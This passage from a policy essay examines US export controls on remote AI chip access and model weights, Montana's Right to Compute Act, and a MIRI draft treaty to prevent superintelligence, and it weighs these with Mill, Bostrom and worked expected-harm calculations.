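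Suppliers must find out about such arrangements in advance. They must obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This allows many more customers to be checked than BIS staff could check themselves, though a seller may be less thorough because it wants the sale.

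BIS exempted chips used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement. Under the exemption, a Chinese company could rent chips to choose videos for an app's users but not to run a chatbot. Katten points out that this conflicts with BIS's explanation of the rule elsewhere, which gives operators of recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

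The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. It therefore does not stop a Chinese developer from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia. American officials can supervise a provider in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, but the customer gets the same computing power from either.

To limit smuggling, BIS also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

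### Doubts about BIS's authority

The rule departs from BIS's older advice that renting out computing power is not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to authorize controls on remote access. Congress has not passed the act. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and WilmerHale reads that announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

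The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order on Anthropic's models because it applies the licence requirement to chips, which export law plainly covers. The government has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods. BIS also treats a data centre's later switch to serving restricted customers as a transfer that needs permission, and its regulations do define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change of use.

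That reasoning is weaker for a data centre that was already serving Chinese customers on 19 November. Its operator has changed nothing, yet BIS requires it to get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing without one.

BIS also claims a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. That rule required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the phrase always covered chips in another country if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Many had read the rule differently, and a court may ask why BIS waited three years to explain it.

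A foreign operator with no American business might ignore all this, but it would still want new chips. According to The Vanguard USA, operators that do not get a licence in time face future export restrictions, and countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their own exports to the United States. The threat of losing access to American chips works only while those chips remain better than the alternatives.

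The effects reported so far concern the host countries more than Chinese developers. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Existing rentals can continue until February, so any effect on Chinese training runs will be hard to see before then.

### The January 2026 condition on weights

In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider some sales of lower-performance AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, but it prohibited the transfer of weights trained on those chips as a condition. Like the 2025 rule on foreign-made weights, this condition extends control from the chips to the weights they are used to train.

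BIS would have difficulty checking compliance because it cannot tell from a file of weights which chips were used to train the model. It would need training records from inside the data centre, or a witness. Its main leverage is the buyer's hope of getting more chips, so the condition should matter most to a company that expects to apply again.

### Penalties and prosecutions

A person who wilfully violates the Export Control Reform Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty for each violation is up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting, which could hurt a chip supplier far more than a fine.

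These amounts are hard to apply to models. A company that sends weights to its own foreign subsidiary may charge nothing, so twice the value of the transaction could be zero. If officials counted every answer to a foreign user as a separate export, a popular service could commit millions of violations in a day.

Prosecutors have used export law mainly against people who smuggle chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a Texas case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. One businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty.

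Prosecutors have used other laws against the theft of AI secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with companies in China. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, and prosecutors did not have to show that Ding had exported anything without a licence. The files described how to build and run the machines that train models but did not include model weights, so even the strictest licence rule for weights would not have covered them.

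## Private liberty, from Montana's Right to Compute Act to a proposed treaty ban

Compared with cases of smuggling or theft, it is harder to decide how far a state may restrict someone who buys a computer, downloads a model and harms nobody. In April 2025 Montana limited its own power to impose such restrictions. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of all but small holdings of AI chips.

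### The Montana Act

Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Montana bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Any limit on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". In *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), its testimony on a similar bill, the technology trade group NetChoice calls this strict scrutiny, the test for content-based limits on speech.

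The term "computational resources" covers hardware, software, algorithms, networks, services and machine learning, so it takes in a graphics card, a file of weights and a subscription to a hosted model. An interest is compelling only if it is "of the highest order" and officials cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
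- acting against fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
- stopping nuisances caused by data centres

The list is open-ended, and a court would almost certainly add the prevention of a biological attack.

The right is weaker than it sounds. It binds only state and local government, so it would not have affected the June 2026 order or any other federal export control. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it, or ban a particular model and declare in the same law that the ban met the test. The words "lawful purposes" weaken it further, because a legislature decides what is lawful. In practice the Act mostly restrains state agencies, counties and towns. Gizmodo's *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket* notes that such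 laws are appearing as large companies race to build data centres, which local governments often want to limit.

The Act also places one duty on private operators. If they let an AI system that makes consequential decisions control a critical facility, they must write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says Montana also requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, but the enacted text contains neither. The bill's title once mentioned shutdown capabilities, which may explain part of the mistake.

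### Similar bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies model bills to conservative state legislators, offers its own *Right to Compute Act* with the same central sentence. A right-to-compute bill in New Hampshire cleared a House committee 15–0 and passed the House by voice vote on 11 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). After a Senate vote in May, it went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

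New Hampshire legislators had also proposed a constitutional amendment, which a later legislature could not have repealed by ordinary vote. The House killed it on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). A similar measure in Idaho failed in committee, and bills in Ohio and South Carolina had not left committee by the spring of 2026.

In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue for these laws on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a think tank. They want governments to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict computing power. In one of their examples, officials tell a family that its home server or local AI system is too powerful to run without special approval. They see California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, as a step in that direction, though they accept that its compute thresholds were meant to cover only the largest developers.

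### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement written for MIRI. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run it. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist.

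| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Prohibited |

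The proposed treaty ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in the 2025 American rule and the 2026 Chinese draft. Under the treaty, the Japanese developers of the LLM-jp-4 models would have needed both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and either could have refused permission.

The chip limit is 16 H100s or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it to a declared, monitored facility. Owners could keep ownership of their chips, and those with small clusters might house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the US government had to seize property, it could pay compensation under the Constitution.

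They chose 16 chips because so few would take a long time to train a dangerous model. At half of their top speed for eight-bit arithmetic:

16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days

The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, but they could pass the limit on further training of an existing model in 73 days with no inspector present. That limit therefore depends partly on owners choosing to obey it.

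The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and more efficient chips. If the technical body banned a line of research outright, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Each government would set penalties strong enough to deter researchers. To check compliance, officials could interview people who used to work in restricted fields and monitor where they work.

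The draft treaty is much stricter about making new models than about possessing existing ones. It does not forbid holding or running an existing model, because Scher and colleagues think stopping people from using weights that are already public is infeasible. It also would not stop people from stripping the safeguards from such a model, because that takes far fewer than 10^22 operations.

If a Montanan kept three servers with eight H100s each in a barn, the Act would require a county to show a compelling reason before forcing their removal. The treaty would require the owner to declare the servers and probably move them. The Act and the treaty would not conflict in court, since Congress would carry out the treaty through federal law.

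Congress already has a bill with a similar aim. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some current models arguably fit this definition, and programmers who could go to prison need a clearer one.

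### Mill and the sale of poisons

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. This harm principle settles few cases by itself, because almost any useful thing can contribute to harm. Mill recognized this difficulty and examined it using the sale of poisons as an example.

Mill thought the state would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. The British offence of possessing a model made to produce child abuse images rests on similar reasoning. But people also bought poison for innocent purposes, and a ban would burden them too. Mill rejected even a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, because it would always add expense and sometimes make the poison impossible to get. He preferred that the seller record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address,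 the quantity and the stated purpose, and call a witness if the buyer had no prescription. These steps would hardly hinder an honest buyer but would make it harder for a murderer to escape detection.

A company that hosts a model can keep a register of this kind, although a log of someone's conversations reveals far more than a record that they bought arsenic. A developer who publishes weights has no way to track everyone who has them, because anyone who downloads the file can pass it on. If a million people had downloaded a model used in an attack, even a complete register would leave the police with a million names to check.

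Records also deter only people who fear being caught. That was adequate for a poison that killed one person at a time, but if a single use could kill thousands, convicting the culprit would come too late for most of the people the law was meant to protect.

The Montana Act may restrain government more than Mill would have. It applies to any "condition" or "permit" that restricts the ordinary use of a computer, so a compulsory register of model users might have to pass the strict test. Mill thought this kind of register reasonable, though he warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them.

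### Punishment for a choice not yet made

A register inconveniences an innocent holder, whereas a possession offence can send them to prison. Criminal lawyers have debated when that is fair, mostly in relation to guns, knives and drugs. In "The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences" (2011), Andrew Ashworth objects that these offences allow courts to convict people who never intended harm, because of what they or someone else might do later. Punishing holders at this stage ignores the fact that they can still decide not to misuse what they have.

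Douglas Husak proposes four tests for crimes of risk in *Overcriminalization* (2008). The risk must be substantial, and the law must reduce it. The state must be entitled to forbid causing the same harm directly. The offender must be culpable to some degree for the harm, not just for breaking a rule.

Making it an offence to possess a general open-weight model would easily pass the test about direct harm, since murder is already a crime, but it would have trouble passing the others. Each holder may pose only a tiny risk, the most dangerous holders are the least likely to obey, and someone who uses a model to write accounting software is not culpable for a pandemic.

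Yet American law punishes unregistered possession of anthrax without proof that the holder meant to use it, and few people object. The best justification is that a scientist who could register but chooses not to has bypassed a procedure that protects everyone else, which is wrong even if the scientist is harmless. This justification depends on a procedure that honest people can complete, so it does not extend to a flat ban on a useful tool.

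The risk can also depend on a stranger's choice. In *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch look for some involvement in the later wrong, such as encouraging or helping with it, in addition to weighing how likely and how grave the eventual harm is against the value of the conduct. They argue that weighing alone would make people answer for whatever others decided to do. A person who strips a model's safeguards and advertises it to hackers is plainly involved, while a developer who publishes a general model after careful testing is much less involved, if at all.

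A duty to guard weights against theft is easier to defend, because a company that leaves them unprotected is held responsible for its own carelessness rather than for the thief's decision.

The draft treaty, by contrast, assumes that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. That is a sensible working rule between governments that distrust each other, because inspectors cannot observe motives and must rely on things they can count, such as chips. Under a criminal statute with the same rule, a court could convict a student who had only misjudged the size of a training run of trying to build something able to destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might explore treating the pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, but only for researchers who act deliberately.

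### Bostrom's argument for prevention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for much stronger prevention in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Almost everyone would have refrained, but a few people in any large population want to cause destruction out of ideology, madness or revenge, and some of them would have wrecked cities. The threat of prison would not have stopped anyone willing to die.

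Bostrom concludes that civilisation would probably be devastated in such a world unless it changed how it governs itself. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. States could try to hold back the technology, reduce the number of people with destructive motives, police everyone closely enough to intercept an attack, or govern the world more effectively together. To illustrate such policing, he imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear. He recognises that such a system could support a tyranny, and he does not recommend introducing it now.

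The argument justifies extreme measures only if a black ball exists and ordinary people can get hold of it. Nobody has used today's open-weight models to cause anything near the level of devastation Bostrom describes, even though millions of people could have tried. Scher and colleagues believe superintelligence would be a worse black ball than easily made nuclear weapons, because its builder might destroy humanity without wanting to. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty.

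### A sum with a million holders

An invented example shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose that a million people hold a model, each has a one in ten million chance of misusing it in a given year, and each misuse kills 10,000 people. With N holders, a yearly chance p and D deaths per misuse:

Expected deaths per year = N × p × D

1,000,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × 10,000 = 1,000

This is an average. In most years nobody would die, and about once a decade an attack would kill 10,000 people. The table changes one number at a time.

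| Change from the example | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 1,000 holders | 1 |
| 100 million holders | 100,000 |
| A misuse chance of one in a billion | 10 |
| A misuse chance of one in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 deaths per misuse | 1 |
| 1 million deaths per misuse | 100,000 |

If the model causes one death a year among a million users, ordinary criminal law is probably enough. At 100,000 deaths a year, more than twice the number on American roads, the case for strict controls is strong.

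The original figure of 1,000, or 0.001 deaths a year per holder, is harder to judge. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and the country has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, which works out to 0.00017 deaths a year per driver. The hypothetical holder is therefore about six times as dangerous as a driver, and states allow people to drive with a license.

A ban would not save all 1,000 people either. Let r be the share of the risk that the ban removes, and L the number of deaths that honest users would have prevented with the model:

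Lives saved per year = r × N × p × D − L

If 95% of holders obey the ban but most people planning attacks do not, r might be only 0.2, and the ban would prevent 200 deaths. If doctors and security teams would have prevented 300 deaths with the same model, the ban would cause a net 100 deaths a year. The figure for p should also exclude any attack that the holder could have carried out just as well without the model.

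A partial control is less valuable in Bostrom's scenario, where one attack could end civilisation. With a million holders and the same chance of misuse, an attack would happen about once every ten years. A ban that removed 90% of the risk would reduce that to once a century. This would be a great success if each attack killed 10,000 people, but in Bostrom's scenario it would only postpone the end of civilisation. His argument therefore leads to nearly perfect policing rather than a moderate licence rule.

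### When nobody knows the numbers

For real models, officials can roughly count downloads, but they have little evidence about p or D. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that p is one in a billion, which would mean 10 deaths a year, and a 10% chance that it is one in 100,000, which would mean 100,000. The average is:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,009

Almost all of this comes from the less likely possibility. An official who relied on the most probable estimate would leave the model unrestricted, while one who relied on the average would want strict controls. Anyone could also raise the average by imagining a slightly worse disaster, so officials should have some evidence for a small probability before they use it to limit people's freedom.

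Years without misuse are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If a million people held the model for ten years and nobody misused it, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that each holder's yearly chance of misusing it was below about three in ten million. That limit is still compatible with 3,000 expected deaths a year.

The Montana Act and the draft treaty resolve this uncertainty in opposite ways. The word "demonstrably" in the Act means that a restriction fails if the government cannot produce the evidence. Scher and colleagues would keep the ban until researchers had a years-long record of success in making AI safe, so development would stay forbidden without that record.

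Neither rule seems right for every case. A developer can release a model after a delay but cannot recall published weights, which favours caution before a release. Time served in prison is also irreversible, and governments seldom give up surveillance systems. When the numbers are unknown, it therefore makes sense to put temporary limits on a few developers who are about to do something irreversible, but much less sense to threaten a million existing holders with prison.

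### Defence and the concentration of power

People who oppose controls answer that defenders need the same models as attackers. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese model to analyse a break-in. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may keep the advantage in some fields, such as biological weapons, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may strike before defenders are ready. Both sides are probably right about different dangers. The defensive argument is much stronger for models that find software flaws than for models that help design viruses, because a company can repair a flaw on millions of machines in a few days, but nobody can vaccinate the world that quickly.

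Restricting a model also leaves it with governments and large companies, which can misuse it too. Suppose ten institutions hold a powerful model, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of abusing it in a way that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, ten times as many as in the example with a million private holders. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they illustrate that limiting a model to fewer holders does not necessarily make it safer.

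Scher and colleagues accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. Their ban would bind governments as well as citizens, so nobody would gain the power it denies to others. That is an advantage over an export rule that lets a country's own armed forces keep what foreigners may not have. But the treaty would concentrate a different power, because at first only the United States and China would sit on its governing council, and either could block a training run in any member country.

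### What enforcement would have to see

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but that sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by supporters of a long pause in training, concedes that nobody may be able to detect someone who trains a small model on a single computer.

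Better training methods would make this worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same control, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall at the same rate, to about five chips after one year and about 0.2 of a chip after four (16 ÷ 3^4). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so within about four years inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers.

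Scher and colleagues consider that prospect morally undesirable and give it as a main reason to restrict research. If nobody improved the methods, the chip limit could stay where it is. The treaty would protect the privacy of everyone with a computer by taking away some of the freedom of AI researchers, who they estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Supporters of a right to compute rarely discuss this tradeoff. It may be good for the public, but it places a heavy burden on the researchers, who have a stronger free speech claim than people who hold weights.

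Monitoring private users would also produce many false alarms. In the example with a million holders, one person misuses the model every ten years. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged 0.1% of holders each year, it would flag 1,000 innocent people a year, or 10,000 for every real attacker.

Controlling chip manufacturing avoids much of this intrusion, because officials would mainly have to supervise a handful of suppliers. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that factories stop making chips capable of training new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are little use for training. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of the researchers, who describe a pause of perhaps ten years. Buyers would lose some freedom, since the makers could set the chips to run only approved models, and whoever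 approved the models would decide what everyone could use.

### Rivals who do not stop

A national control is also less useful if people can switch to a foreign model, as Americans already can. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused work on the most advanced systems, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

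The treaty would address this by covering every country. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed outside. If sanctions failed, they could sabotage or bomb a facility developing superintelligence, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Force might be proportionate if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but a mistaken strike could start a war. A rule enforced this way needs much better evidence than a requirement that a company keep records.

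### Conditions for a justified control

These arguments suggest that a state should restrict a private person's access to a model only if the control meets eight conditions:

1. The model must add substantially to the harm that people could do to others without it.
2. The control must reduce the total risk, after allowing for people who ignore it, people who switch to another model and the good uses that are lost.
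3. No lighter measure would work nearly as well. Officials should first consider records of use, duties on hosts and a duty to secure the file.
4. People with a legitimate use must have an affordable way to get permission, with a deadline and an appeal, unless the model has no legitimate use.
5. The rule must be clear enough for people to check in advance. Nobody should go to prison without knowing what they held, and people who supply others should answer only for carelessness or for involvement in the misuse.
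6. The limits must also bind the state and large companies, unless there is evidence that they are less likely to misuse the model.
7. Enforcement must concentrate on factories, data centres, hosts and developers before it reaches into homes.
8. The control must lapse unless officials renew it with fresh evidence.

A greater danger can justify a heavier burden, but officials must still meet the second condition, because a ban that doesn't work punishes people without making anyone safer. The most difficult case is a model that could kill millions and is already on many private computers. Mill's register would come too late, and a possession offence would miss the people most likely to misuse the model, so a state would do better to put its effort into defences and controlling the next release.

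The last condition matters because models and defences change quickly. The draft treaty provides for a review every three years, but any amendment needs the agreement of every member of the governing council. At first, either the United States or China could therefore keep a limit in place after the evidence no longer supported it. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence afterwards.
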